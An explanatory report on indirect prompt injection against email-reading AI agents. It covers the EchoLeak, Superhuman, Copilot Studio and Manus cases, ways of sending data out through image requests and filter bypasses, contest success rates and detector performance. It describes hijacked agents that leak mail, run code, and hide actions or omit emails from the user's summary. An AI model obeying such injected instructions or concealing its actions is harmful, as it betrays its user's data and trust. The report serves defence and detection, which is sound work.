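# Prompt injection in email-reading AI agents, and detecting it from unusual actions

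## What is an email-reading agent, and how can a message give it orders?

An email-reading agent is a language model that manages a person's mail by calling software tools. It searches the inbox, opens messages and documents, drafts replies and, if its owner permits, sends them. Large companies are bringing such agents to the public. Google presented one, Gemini Spark, in May 2026. It connects to Gmail, Calendar and Drive, and the software developer Simon Willison expects a great many people to pass very sensitive data through it (*163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*).

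Anyone who has the owner's email address can send text to the model, and the model may mistake that text for an order. The agent then follows the sender's instructions using its owner's access. Security researchers call this technique prompt injection. Its most common aim is exfiltration, which means sending private data to someone who has no right to it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C doubts that developers will ever eliminate the problem. Among other measures, he advises them to work out what normal use of their system looks like and to log enough, including tool use, to notice suspicious activity. Anomaly detection builds on the same idea. A detector compares what an agent does with a record or model of normal behaviour and flags departures. It might catch an agent that usually reads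 mail and writes drafts but one morning sends a file to an unknown address.

### The agent's loop

A plain chatbot produces one answer per question, while an agent works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for OpenAI's programming agent. A mail agent uses the same loop with different tools.

The program around the model first builds a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request. It converts this text into tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a fragment of text, and the model generates more tokens in response. The response is either a final answer or a request for a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments, such as a recipient and a message body. The model cannot open a mailbox itself, so the program executes the call, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model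 again. This loop repeats until the model answers the user without requesting another tool call.

Bolin points out that each new prompt in Codex begins with an exact copy of the previous one. An email the agent opened at its second step is therefore still in the input at its ninth, alongside the user's request. The program condenses the prompt only when it grows too long.

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, write the same loop down formally. At step t the model's context is

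Hₜ = (T, A₁ … Aₜ₋₁, O₁ … Oₜ₋₁)

where T is the user's task, the A's are the agent's past actions and the O's are the observations, meaning whatever the tools returned. The model draws its next action Aₜ from a probability distribution that depends on Hₜ. An attacker in this setting cannot touch T, the developer's instructions or the model itself. But an attacker who can write one of the observations has altered Hₜ, and from the altered context the same model may draw a different action.

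### A user, five tools and an uneventful morning

Joan Pryce, an invented user, runs the office of a small surveying firm. Her four contacts are Tom Hale, a colleague; Dilip Rao, the firm's outside accountant; Greta Sommer, a client; and Owen Pryce, her brother. Her agent has five tools: search mail, read mail, read file, send mail and fetch URL, which retrieves a web page. One morning she types: "Summarise today's mail and draft replies." This is a very ordinary request for a mail assistant, and He et al. use nearly the same one to illustrate the problem.

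Everything the agent does for that one request makes up a run. The action log is the ordered record of the run's tool calls, their arguments and what they returned (research papers also call it a trace or a trajectory). On a day without an attack, Joan's looks like this:

| Step | Tool call | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search mail: received today | Four messages, with senders and subjects |
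| 2 | Read mail: message 1 | Greta Sommer asks whether the quoted fee covers the site visit |
| 3 | Read file: fee schedule | The firm's current prices; site visits are included |
| 4 | Read mail: message 2 | Dilip Rao wants September's receipts by Friday |
| 5 | Read mail: message 3 | Tom Hale has moved Thursday's meeting to three o'clock |
| 6 | Read mail: message 4 | An equipment dealer, not among Joan's contacts, offers a demonstration |
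| 7 | No call | Final answer to Joan: a summary and four draft replies |

A real log holds the same information in a stricter format. Bolin shows each call as two entries. The first has the tool's name, its arguments and an identifier, and the second has the same identifier and the tool's output.

The drafts are part of the answer at step 7, and Joan decides whether to send them. The agent never used send mail or fetch URL. It has them because on other days she asks it to send a reply or check a web page. At step 3, the agent opened the fee schedule, which Joan had not mentioned, because a client's question made it relevant. So even in a clean run, the content of an email influences which tools the agent calls, and an assistant could hardly be useful otherwise.

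### Why the model cannot simply tell Joan from the dealer

By step 7, the model's input contains the developer's instructions, Joan's request, a price list and four emails, one of them from a stranger. Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that all of this gets "glued together into a sequence of tokens", so Joan's sentence and the dealer's sentences reach the model as tokens in the same sequence.

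Developers do label the parts of a prompt. Each item in a Codex prompt has a role that indicates how much weight its content should have, with system first, then developer, user and assistant. Many agents add a role for tool output, which the model should use as information and never obey. These labels are part of the same stream of tokens as the text they mark, and the model has to learn in training what they imply. No separate mechanism stops it from following instructions that appear under the wrong label.

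Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined internal activations to see how well models learn this. They wrapped identical passages in different role tags and trained simple classifiers to recognise the role from the activations, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied the classifiers to conversations in which tag and style disagreed. The internal representation mostly followed the style: text that sounded like a user's was represented as a user's, even under a tool tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. The method requires access to a model's internals, which outsiders do not have for closed commercial models, and the correlation could have other causes. Still, the results are fairly direct evidence that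 the tags are weaker than their designers intended.

SQL injection is a similar problem in older software, and it has a solution. An attacker types a database command into a form field, such as the one for a username, and a carelessly written program pastes it into a query that the database executes. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's data separately, so the database never interprets the data as a command. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) compared prompt injection to SQL injection and hoped for a language model with separate inputs for instructions and data. By April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture. David C now considers the comparison dangerous because it suggests that a similar solution exists. A language model only predicts the next token from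 the text so far, without a database's built-in separation of commands and data.

He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges gets to act on their behalf. Programmers can fix the classical kind, but he thinks that with a language model they can only make the confusion rarer and limit the damage. Willison says training at the leading laboratories has made their newest models much harder to hijack, though he would not rely on that training where an attack could do irreversible harm.

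A perfect label would not settle everything either. Dilip's email contains an instruction to send September's receipts by Friday, and Joan wants her agent to consider it when drafting a reply. An agent that discarded every instruction in the inbox would be of little use to her. The difficulty grows with the breadth of the user's request. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* advises users against telling an agent to review their email and take whatever action it thinks necessary, because such a broad request makes it easier for hidden content to mislead the model. Some requests hand the decision over completely, as in an example from He and colleagues where a user asks the agent to complete the to-do list in a file that an attacker can edit. Their defence does not try to stop such cases, because the user has authorised the attacker's text to decide what happens. Joan's request is narrower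 because she asked for drafts, and no email can give the agent permission to send anything.

### Direct and indirect injection

Preamble privately reported the flaw on 3 May 2022, before it had a name, according to the company's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). The flaw drew public attention that September, when Riley Goodside posted examples in which text given to GPT-3 to translate made it write something else instead. The next day, Willison proposed the term "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection. He was concerned about applications that join a developer's instructions to whatever a user types in.

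Goodside's examples are direct injection, in which the attacker supplies the prompt. People often confuse this with jailbreaking, which means getting a model to produce content that its maker has forbidden. Willison insists on the difference because developers who miss it tend to conclude that the worst outcome is an embarrassing answer, and that this is the model vendor's problem.

This report is about indirect prompt injection, in which someone other than the user places instructions in content that the agent will read, to make it do something the user did not ask for. The user's own request is innocent, and the user is the victim. The attacker needs no account on the system and no contact with the model, only a way to get text into something it will retrieve. Greshake, Endres and colleagues examined these attacks in *Not what you've signed up for* in February 2023. They compared processing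 such text to running arbitrary code from a stranger, and demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat and on test applications they had built.

The 2023 paper also distinguishes passive delivery, where the attacker plants text on a web page and waits for a search to bring it up, from active delivery, for which its main example is email. An attacker can send an email to a chosen person, who doesn't have to do anything to receive it. The paper describes an assistant that reads messages containing instructions, looks up personal data and sends mail accordingly. This was largely a forecast at the time, but researchers have since made commercial mail assistants, including Microsoft 365 Copilot and Superhuman, leak data in this way.

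### What an attacker needs

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out. An agent that reads a stranger's text but lacks either of the other two capabilities can't leak private data this way. Meta turned a similar list into a design rule, the Agents Rule of Two. Under this rule, an agent that needs all three properties within one session should not operate autonomously, and its actions need human approval or another reliable check. Meta's third property is a little wider than Willison's because it also covers changes of state, such as deleting a file.

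An ordinary mail assistant has all three. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a commentary on the rule, reproduces Meta's breakdown for a mail bot: spam is the untrusted data, the inbox is the private data, and new emails are the way to send data out. Joan's five tools divide as follows.

| Tool | Reaches private data | Brings in outsiders' text | Can carry data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search mail | Yes | Yes, in subject lines | No |
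| Read mail | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read file | Yes | If an outsider wrote or edited the file | No |
| Send mail | No | No | Yes |
| Fetch URL | No | Yes | Yes, within the address it requests |

*Agentic Email*, an article on Martin Fowler's website, notes that many services reset passwords by email. An attacker who can make an agent forward messages may therefore be able to take over the owner's other accounts as well as read their correspondence.

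Security engineers use source-sink analysis to describe the same exposure more generally, and OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) applies it to agents. A source is a channel through which an outsider can influence the agent, and a sink is an action that can do harm in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. An attack needs both. The trifecta covers only data theft, while source-sink analysis also covers an agent that deletes files on a stranger's orders. For Joan's agent, the main source is read mail and the main sink is send mail, and fetch URL can serve as either. A deleted file can be restored from a backup, but disclosure can't be undone, as UT Austin's *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* notes.

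Making the agent safe would require removing one of its three capabilities, and email leaves little choice about which. mbgsec asks how to tell untrusted messages from private ones when both are in the same inbox. David C recommends a strict principle, which he attributes to an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Under that principle, Joan's agent would have lost access to her files and outgoing mail as soon as it opened the dealer's offer at step 6. The remaining option is to remove the agent's ability to send information out. *Agentic Email* describes one person who gives an agent read-only access to mail and no internet connection, and has it write drafts in a plain text file for review. Joan's agent could have done that morning's work under the same restrictions, since it used neither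 send mail nor fetch URL. But it had both tools, and anyone who emailed her that day could have asked it to use them.

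## How does one email lead to stolen data?

Five things have to happen, in order, before an email to Joan Pryce ends in stolen data. The message has to reach her mailbox (delivery), and her agent has to read it (retrieval). The model then has to act on the instruction inside (adoption). The agent has to get hold of private data (collection), and the data has to travel to a place where the attacker can read it (transmission). The chance of a theft is therefore a product:

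P(theft) = P(delivery) × P(retrieval) × P(adoption) × P(collection) × P(transmission)

where each factor is the chance that a stage succeeds once all the earlier ones have. Training a model to resist injected instructions lowers only the adoption factor. Closing every way out of the system sets the transmission factor to zero, however badly the model behaves.

### What has to go right for the attacker

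Getting a malicious email to the agent is usually easy. In *EchoLeak*, a case study of an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe an attacker who can only send an employee an email. The message is text with no malicious attachment, so ordinary mail security has little to detect.

Whether the agent retrieves the attacker's email depends on how it chooses what to read. An agent that summarises the day's mail reads all of it, including any message the attacker sends that day. An assistant that answers questions first searches for relevant material, so the attacker has to guess what somebody will ask about. Some companies set up agents that start work whenever a message arrives, which also lets the attacker choose when the agent runs.

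The attack works only if the model treats text in the email as an instruction. Many vendors put a classifier in front of the model to catch injected text, and in those systems the email must also look harmless to the classifier. How often such emails succeed varies widely between models.

Collecting the data may take no extra step. By the time Joan's agent opened the dealer's offer, its context already held three other emails and the firm's fee schedule. To get anything else, the agent would have to search or open files, and it can only take what its permissions let it access. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, a report by the security firm PromptArmor on flaws in a family of office products, includes an example of this limit. Grammarly's document agent had much the same leak as its sister products, but it appeared to process only the open document and the user's own queries, so sensitive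 and hostile text would seldom have been in its context together.

Stolen data needs a way out (a sink), which doesn't have to be a tool. Many chat windows display an image in an answer by requesting it from a web address. If a hijacked model writes private data into that address, the request delivers the data to whoever runs the server, and the user sees a broken picture or a single grey pixel. Because the agent doesn't have to call send mail or fetch URL, such a run in Joan's action log could match the clean one in every tool call and differ only in the final answer at step 7. A detector that examined only tool calls would have nothing to flag.

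### EchoLeak

The best-documented case used this kind of sink. Aim Security, an AI security start-up, found that one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak confidential data, and named the flaw EchoLeak. Copilot is the assistant in Outlook, Teams and other Office programs, and it can access any mail and files its user can read. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means that before the model answers a question, the system searches for relevant documents and messages and adds them to the prompt.

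The attacker's email therefore had to turn up in one of those searches. SecurityWeek's *'EchoLeak' AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that the email could mention subjects employees commonly ask about, such as onboarding or leave of absence. When the victim asked Copilot about one of those subjects, the search returned the attacker's email along with the company's own documents. Reddy and Gujral consider this mixing a failure in itself, because it breaks the principle that each part of a system should have only the access it needs.

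Aim Security called the attack "zero-click" because the victim never had to open the email or click a link. Somebody still had to ask Copilot a question that matched the email, though in a large company somebody probably would. The firm's claim that the attack "does not rely on specific user behavior" is therefore a little overstated.

At the adoption stage, Microsoft had a classifier to detect what it calls cross-prompt injection attempts. The email read like a business request to its human recipient and mentioned neither Copilot nor AI, and the classifier let it through. The email also contained a request to leave it out of the answer, so the victim would not see where the answer came from.

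Copilot then collected the most sensitive details in its context. SecurityWeek says these came from the user's earlier chats, while Reddy and Gujral refer to internal files and messages. Both accounts could be right, since the context can contain all of these.

Getting the data out was harder, because Copilot could not send email on its own and Microsoft had added two safeguards. One was an output filter that removed external links from Copilot's answers, but it missed one way of writing them. The victim would still have had to click the link, so the researchers made its address load as an image, which the chat window requested automatically.

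The remaining obstacle was the content security policy, a list of the domains from which a page may load material. It blocked the attacker's server, but it allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request. The browser could therefore send the data to this service, which forwarded it to the attacker's server.

The classifier checked the email's wording, the filter checked how links were written, and the policy checked the first domain contacted. None of them compared the outgoing data with the user's request. Someone who asks about parental leave has not asked Copilot to send the contents of a project file to an outside server. Anomaly detection is meant to find this sort of mismatch, though here a detector would have had to inspect both the answer and the traffic it caused.

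Microsoft registered the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 and rated it critical. Its severity score was 9.3 out of 10, as TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports. Aim Security had told Microsoft about it in January 2025. Microsoft began repairs by April, completed the fix on its own servers in May, and published its advisory on 11 June, the day Aim Security released its research. Customers had nothing to install, and Microsoft knew of no exploitation. (Some accounts confuse EchoLeak with SearchLeak, a separate flaw from 2026.)

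Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system. "Weaponized" is a strong word for a flaw that, as far as anyone knows, only its discoverers used. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, considers EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. It was new mainly because it needed no click and worked on an assistant as widely used as Copilot, which more than 10,000 businesses had adopted by mid-2024.

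Copilot has since been changed to strip certain links and embedded images from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to exclude external communications from the material Copilot uses in some contexts, though its answers may then miss a relevant email. These measures limit what Copilot can retrieve and transmit, but they don't make the model any better at distinguishing between a request and a document.

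### Other ways out

Three later disclosures differ from EchoLeak mainly in what the hijacked agent did last. The last column below uses the definition of a tool call from Joan's example.

| Case | What started the run | Sink | Would the harmful step appear as a tool call? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | A question on a subject the email mentioned | Image request through a Microsoft service | No |
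| Superhuman | A request to summarise recent mail | Image request to a Google form, or a web page fetch | Only for the page fetch |
| Copilot Studio replica | The arrival of the email | An email to the attacker | Yes |
| Manus | Reading a message through Gmail | Code run on the agent's server | Yes |

Superhuman is an email program with a built-in assistant. In PromptArmor's demonstration, the user asked the assistant to summarise the last hour's mail, which included an unopened message with an injected instruction. The assistant wrote the contents of the other messages into the address of an image, and the browser requested that address. Superhuman's content security policy allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms. Willison (2026), in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, identifies that rule as the root cause, because a form on the domain stores data that arrives in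 such a request. The attacker could then read the victim's mail in the form's responses. PromptArmor obtained the full text of several sensitive emails in one answer, and parts of more than 40 emails on another occasion.

A stricter list of domains would not have been enough, because Superhuman's assistant could also open any web page to answer questions. An injected instruction could make it request a page on the attacker's server and include mailbox data in the address. This version at least leaves a tool call in the log, with the stolen text in its arguments.

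PromptArmor reported the first flaws on Friday 5 December 2025, and Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features the following Monday. Further findings and patches followed before the joint disclosure on 12 January 2026. In April, PromptArmor reported to OpenAI that OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, leaked a user's emails to a Google form in the same way when asked to triage a mailbox. The leaked emails included legal correspondence and financial planning. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

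In the Copilot Studio case, the sink was outgoing email, the most obvious one for a mail agent. Copilot Studio is Microsoft's platform for companies to build their own agents. McKinsey had used it to build a customer-service agent, which Microsoft promoted as a flagship example. Sharbat (2025), in *A Copilot Studio Story 2*, describes how the security firm Zenity built and attacked a simplified replica of it. The replica started work on any email that reached its inbox, whoever sent it.

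Zenity had already got the replica to reveal the names of its data sources and tools, and used this knowledge to write two more emails. In response to one, the agent sent the attacker's address the full contents of a file on customer accounts, about ten rows in this cut-down version. In response to the other, it sent dozens of records from Salesforce, the customer database connected to it. No employee had asked the agent anything, so nobody was waiting for an answer that might have looked odd.

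Sending email and looking up customer data were both part of this agent's normal job. Only the recipient and the amount of data showed that this run was an attack. A detector that recorded which tools the agent used, but not their arguments, could easily have mistaken the attack for an ordinary customer enquiry.

Zenity reported the flaw on 21 February 2025. Microsoft fixed it on 24 April, rated it critical and paid a bounty of $8,000. Sharbat infers from his own tests that the fix is mainly a classifier that blocks the emails Zenity had used, and he expects differently worded ones to get past it. He advises companies to specify which addresses may trigger an agent. This blocks most attackers at the retrieval stage, before the model can adopt their instructions.

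TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports a 2026 test of Manus, a general-purpose agent that can run code. Security researchers at Salt Labs connected Manus to Gmail and sent it an email containing a hidden instruction. Manus told its owner that the email was malicious, but the researchers concluded that the agent had already been trying to follow the instruction when a security mechanism interrupted it.

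They then sent harmless code in disguise. The agent ran it, apparently while trying to decode and display it, and warned its owner only afterwards. In a real attack, that warning would have come too late to stop the code from running. Nothing was stolen, so the test demonstrated a hijack but not exfiltration. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, and the attack no longer works.

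Embrace the Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* describes an earlier attack on Manus, in which injected text made the agent open an internal server to the public internet and pass on the server's address and password. The agent had a tool for opening internal servers to the internet and could use it without human approval.

AI browsers can act in any account where their user is logged in. When Zenity reported attacks on them, some companies replied that the browsers' behaviour was intended, according to Notebookcheck. Perplexity blocked its browser's access to the file system, but Zenity got around the fix twice.

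### Text that software reads and people do not

A mail program shows its user a formatted message, while an agent often receives the underlying source, which can differ considerably from what the user sees. Daniel Rapp of the email-security company Proofpoint points out in IEEE Spectrum that the email standard allows headers, plain text and HTML (the formatting language of web pages), and that a reader does not see all of it.

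The sender controls an email's formatting and can make text too small or too pale to notice. The sender can also use invisible characters, or put text in comments and metadata, which a program processes but doesn't display. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) describes several of these methods on web pages, and they also work in email because both use HTML. Researchers at the security company Forcepoint tested hidden text on an email summariser in a laboratory. According to ReversingLabs, the hidden text changed the summary without giving the reader any sign of tampering. The summariser had no defences, so the test is weak evidence about commercial products.

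Many attacks work without hidden text. PromptArmor used white text on a white background against Superhuman, but stresses that its attack "does not depend on the concealment", because the victim need not open the email. The Copilot Studio replica had no human reader to hide instructions from, and the EchoLeak email could pass for office correspondence. A filter that strips invisible text from incoming mail is worth having, but it would not stop versions of these attacks written in visible text.

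Hidden text is also weak evidence that someone is targeting an agent. In 2026, Microsoft investigated a sharp rise in emails containing invisible characters, which are also used in prompt injection. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are adapting ASCII smuggling for mass phishing campaigns* reports that the messages Microsoft sampled contained no instructions to an assistant. The senders used the characters to keep spam filters from recognising financial keywords, and this pattern accounted for about 96% of the flagged volume.

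Other phishers hide large amounts of innocent text in an email so that a filter will classify the whole message as harmless. The email-security company Barracuda counted more than a million such attacks, according to Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in 'text salting' phishing attacks* (2026). Sublime Security, another email-security company, found an Adidas newsletter hidden in one email and an entire romance novel in another. Speaking of the attempts to fool AI filters, its engineer Luke Wescott told IT Brew, "We did not see it work." These campaigns target the software that decides whether to deliver a message, and the hidden text may contain no instructions for a mail agent to follow.

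### Demonstrations and observed crime

Researchers staged all the thefts described so far. There is much less evidence that criminals use email this way, and some of that evidence is about something else.

In July 2025, Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) reported that the company's analysts had found malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails. IDM's fuller text of *Threat Spotlight* names no victim, and its example is a Copilot vulnerability that Microsoft had already fixed. A month later, a phishing campaign against Gmail users appeared to contain hidden prompts. But *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2025) describes their likely target as automated security analysis, another filter rather than a user's assistant.

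*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that Barracuda reported on 7 October 2026, in which each email targeted both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. The recipient saw a password-protected attachment, with the password in the message, and opening it would lead to stolen credentials or malware. The email also contained a hidden instruction to the assistant. If the recipient overlooked the email, the assistant might draw attention to it by presenting it as legitimate or urgent in a summary.

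The sample got through reputation checks partly because it came from a public-sector domain and listed the same mailbox as sender and recipient. It had also received a trusted spam score. This observed attack therefore passed the delivery stage, and it was designed for the next two. Unlike in EchoLeak, the assistant sends nothing. Instead, it misleads a person, who then causes the damage by opening the file. A record of the assistant's tool calls would probably look normal, since a misleading summary requires the same calls as an accurate one.

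Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was or how many assistants followed the instruction. It also described other examples, including an invoice email with hidden text that was meant to add a false task to the summary, telling the reader to change a supplier's payment details. If an employee did so, the firm would lose money without any data leaving through the agent.

On the open web, Google found a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026, after searching an archive of public pages that grows by two to three billion pages a month. Help Net Security reports that figure alongside a parallel investigation by Forcepoint. Many of the injections were pranks or attempts to influence AI summaries, but some were aimed at stealing access keys, deleting files or making payments. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint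 saw the same templates on several domains and suspected organised tooling. Without the starting number, we can't tell how common the attacks are.

An attacker can also plant an instruction without profiting from it. In July 2026, the security company Zscaler described a website with hidden instructions for AI agents to pay a small fee in cryptocurrency. When Zscaler tested 26 models in its own sandbox, 4 of them paid. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that the attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the site requested. The wallet therefore provides no evidence that any agent paid outside the sandbox.

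There is one claim of a live attack on a customer's machine. Forever Security says it found a planted instruction file that directed a programming agent to install malware and send out session tokens, which give access to logged-in accounts. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports the company's statement that it stopped the attack before any meaningful damage. The file was in a downloads folder, probably left there by a website, and the attack did not involve email.

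Criminals are discussing prompt injection. The threat-intelligence company Bitsight followed 16 underground forums from February to August 2026 and found that combined mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and a common protocol for connecting agents to tools rose by 67% (Help Net Security, *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, 2026). Only one of those three topics is an attack, so the figure measures interest more than use.

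Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (May 2026) reports no more than a handful of confirmed victims of prompt injection. Because Darktrace sells email protection, it has a commercial reason to report a larger number, so this is probably a fair account of what was known. It may still be an undercount, because some of these thefts would be hard for victims to discover. In 2025, the security company Radware showed that a crafted email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research mode leak data from a connected Gmail account. According to The Decoder, the data left from OpenAI's cloud without passing through the victim's computer or company firewall, and the user had no trace of it to find.

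## How often do these attacks succeed against current models?

Nobody has a reliable count of attacks on real mailboxes, so estimates of how often they succeed come from staged tests. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Published rates range from 0% to 100% because models differ greatly in how well they resist, and researchers differ in how they choose attacks, what they count as a success and how many attempts they allow.

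### A contest against a simulated mail assistant

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest, held between December 2024 and April 2025, that produced one of the largest public collections of attack emails. The 839 participants tried to make a mail assistant send a message its user had not requested. They made 461,640 submissions, containing 208,095 distinct prompts. Each participant wrote the subject and body of an email, and the organisers' software placed it in a mailbox of synthetic messages. A simulated user then made a request that was fixed for each level of the contest.

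| Level | The user's request | Emails the model read | What the attack had to cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summarise the two most recent emails | Two, always including the attacker's | An email with a set word to a set address |
| 2 | Summarise the ten most recent emails | Ten, with the attacker's in the middle | The same |
| 3 | A question about a named project | The ten that a search ranked highest | The same |
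| 4 | A question about a quarterly budget | The ten that a search ranked highest | An email with the profit forecast from another message |

A submission succeeded only if the email reached the model, the defence in use did not flag it, and the assistant called the send-mail tool with the right recipient and content. The first three levels tested whether a stranger could make the assistant send mail at all, and only level 4 required exfiltration.

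Less than 1% of the roughly 371,000 submissions in the first phase met every condition. About 180,000 reached the model undetected. The assistant called the tool in about 7,200 of those cases and got both the recipient and the content right in about 3,000. Emails that the defences flagged triggered the tool about 19% of the time, compared with 4% for undetected emails, so wording that got past a detector was apparently less likely to make the assistant call the tool.

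The contest used two models that are now old, Microsoft's Phi-3-medium and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. For GPT-4o-mini, level 1 was the hardest to attack, even though the attacker's email was one of only two given to the model. At least for that model, attackers had a better chance when the request was to summarise a longer list of messages.

For the second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences and kept only levels 1 and 2. In that phase, no submission beat GPT-4o-mini when all the defences were active. The organisers changed several defences at once, so the result does not show which change was responsible.

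### The same attacks on other models

After the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed its attacks on models the participants had not faced. The attack success rate was 58% for GPT-4o, 47% for GPT-5 mini and 23% for GPT-5 with a high level of reasoning. It was 32% for Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection.

These rates are far higher than the contest's own 1%, partly because the replay counted any unauthorised tool call as a success, even if a detector would have caught the attack or the call had the wrong recipient. The replayed emails had probably also worked before, since only about 11% of first-phase submissions triggered the tool at all, and a random sample of them is unlikely to have reached 58% on GPT-4o. The 58% therefore measures how often attacks that worked on one model also work on another, not the chance that any given malicious email works.

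The replay also casts doubt on some low attack success rates from established benchmarks. SecAlign's rate was below 5% on these benchmarks, and GPT-5's was at most 0.2% on those that test agents. Many of these benchmarks reuse a few fixed templates, while the contest's attacks came from hundreds of people, many of whom wrote messages that resembled ordinary office email. A model that resists the templates may still obey a plausible request from a made-up colleague.

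To test whether the old techniques could produce new attacks, the researchers had GPT-5.4 sort successful second-phase emails into 12 families and write 500 new emails. Of these, 90 (18%) worked against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 (2%) against GPT-5.2, again counting any unauthorised tool call as a success. A persistent attacker would revise the emails that failed, but the researchers did not, so these rates are poor estimates of either model's worst-case vulnerability.

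These figures don't measure how often attacks succeed in the real world. The participants knew how the defences worked and what the user would ask, and they could see on the contest website which conditions each attempt had met. A criminal who writes to Joan Pryce would usually have to guess all of this. The participants also faced no penalty for failed attempts. The tests guarantee delivery, the first factor in the chance of a theft, and in the first two levels they guarantee retrieval as well.

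### Detectors that read the incoming email

The contest also provides a good test of detectors that inspect an email's text before the agent acts on it. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran several detectors on the emails that had triggered the tool, 25,323 from the first phase and 3,688 from the second. A detector's recall is the share of those emails it flagged. They measured false alarms on 1,000 real emails from Enron, an energy company whose staff emails became a public research dataset.

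| Detector | Recall, first phase | Recall, second phase | False alarms on Enron mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier (two versions) | 60% and 68% | 43% and 49% | 0% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3 | 76% | 90% | 4.0% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-4 | 88% | 99.8% | 5.7% |
| Language-model judge | 99.4% | 96.5% | 5.0% |

The text classifier is Microsoft's Prompt Shield, a commercial product trained to recognise injected instructions. The judge is a general language model prompted to flag injections. TaskTracker compares a model's internal activations before and after it reads the outside text, so it needs access to those activations.

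The classifier never raised a false alarm on the Enron mail, but it missed about a third of the first-phase attacks, even in its better version, and more than half of the second-phase attacks. The judge caught nearly all the attacks but flagged one in twenty harmless emails. At that rate, Joan's four messages a day would produce a false alarm about once every five days. Flagging every email that at least one detector classified as an attack raised first-phase recall to 99.8%, but a combination of this kind also flagged 10% of the Enron mail. Abdelnabi and colleagues consider that rate too high for real use without further calibration.

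The columns may not describe exactly the same settings. For the recall test, the researchers set the classifier and TaskTracker to a strict threshold that produced no false alarms on their synthetic emails, but for the Enron test they used the contest's settings. The real trade-off for those two detectors could be somewhat better or worse than the table shows.

High recall on a collection of past attacks did not stop determined teams either. On level 4 with GPT-4o-mini, 60% of the teams that tried eventually beat the text classifier, 32% beat the judge and 17% beat all the defences together. Across all levels, the teams that succeeded had needed an average of 89 failed submissions against the classifier and 506 against the judge, with very wide variation between teams. The judge made an attack much more expensive, though hardly impossible for someone with a free afternoon and a script. (How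 attackers adapt to detectors is a subject for a later section.)

Text detectors have trouble because harmless mail is full of instructions, such as Dilip Rao's request for September's receipts. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that future detectors check whom an instruction addresses and whether the proposed action is what the user asked for. The second check requires looking at the agent's actions, as the detectors in later sections do.

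### Attacks that the user does not notice

An agent's owner usually reads only its final answer, so a hijacked agent is more dangerous if that answer doesn't mention its unusual actions. The security company Gray Swan took this into account in a competition it ran with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports 271,588 attempts from the competition, after removing duplicates, by 464 participants against 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3.2%. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

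The competition had 41 scenarios: 18 with assistants that use tools, 15 with programming agents and 8 with agents that operate a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of the injection or the action. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the answer. Seven scenarios required only the action.

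One scenario resembles Joan's morning. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the inbox includes a fake marketing message with an injected instruction. In the successful attack, the assistant marks an email about a critical contract deadline as read and omits it from the summary. The user sees a normal list of messages and misses the deadline. Nothing leaves the mailbox, and the only trace in the action log is a routine call to mark one email as read.

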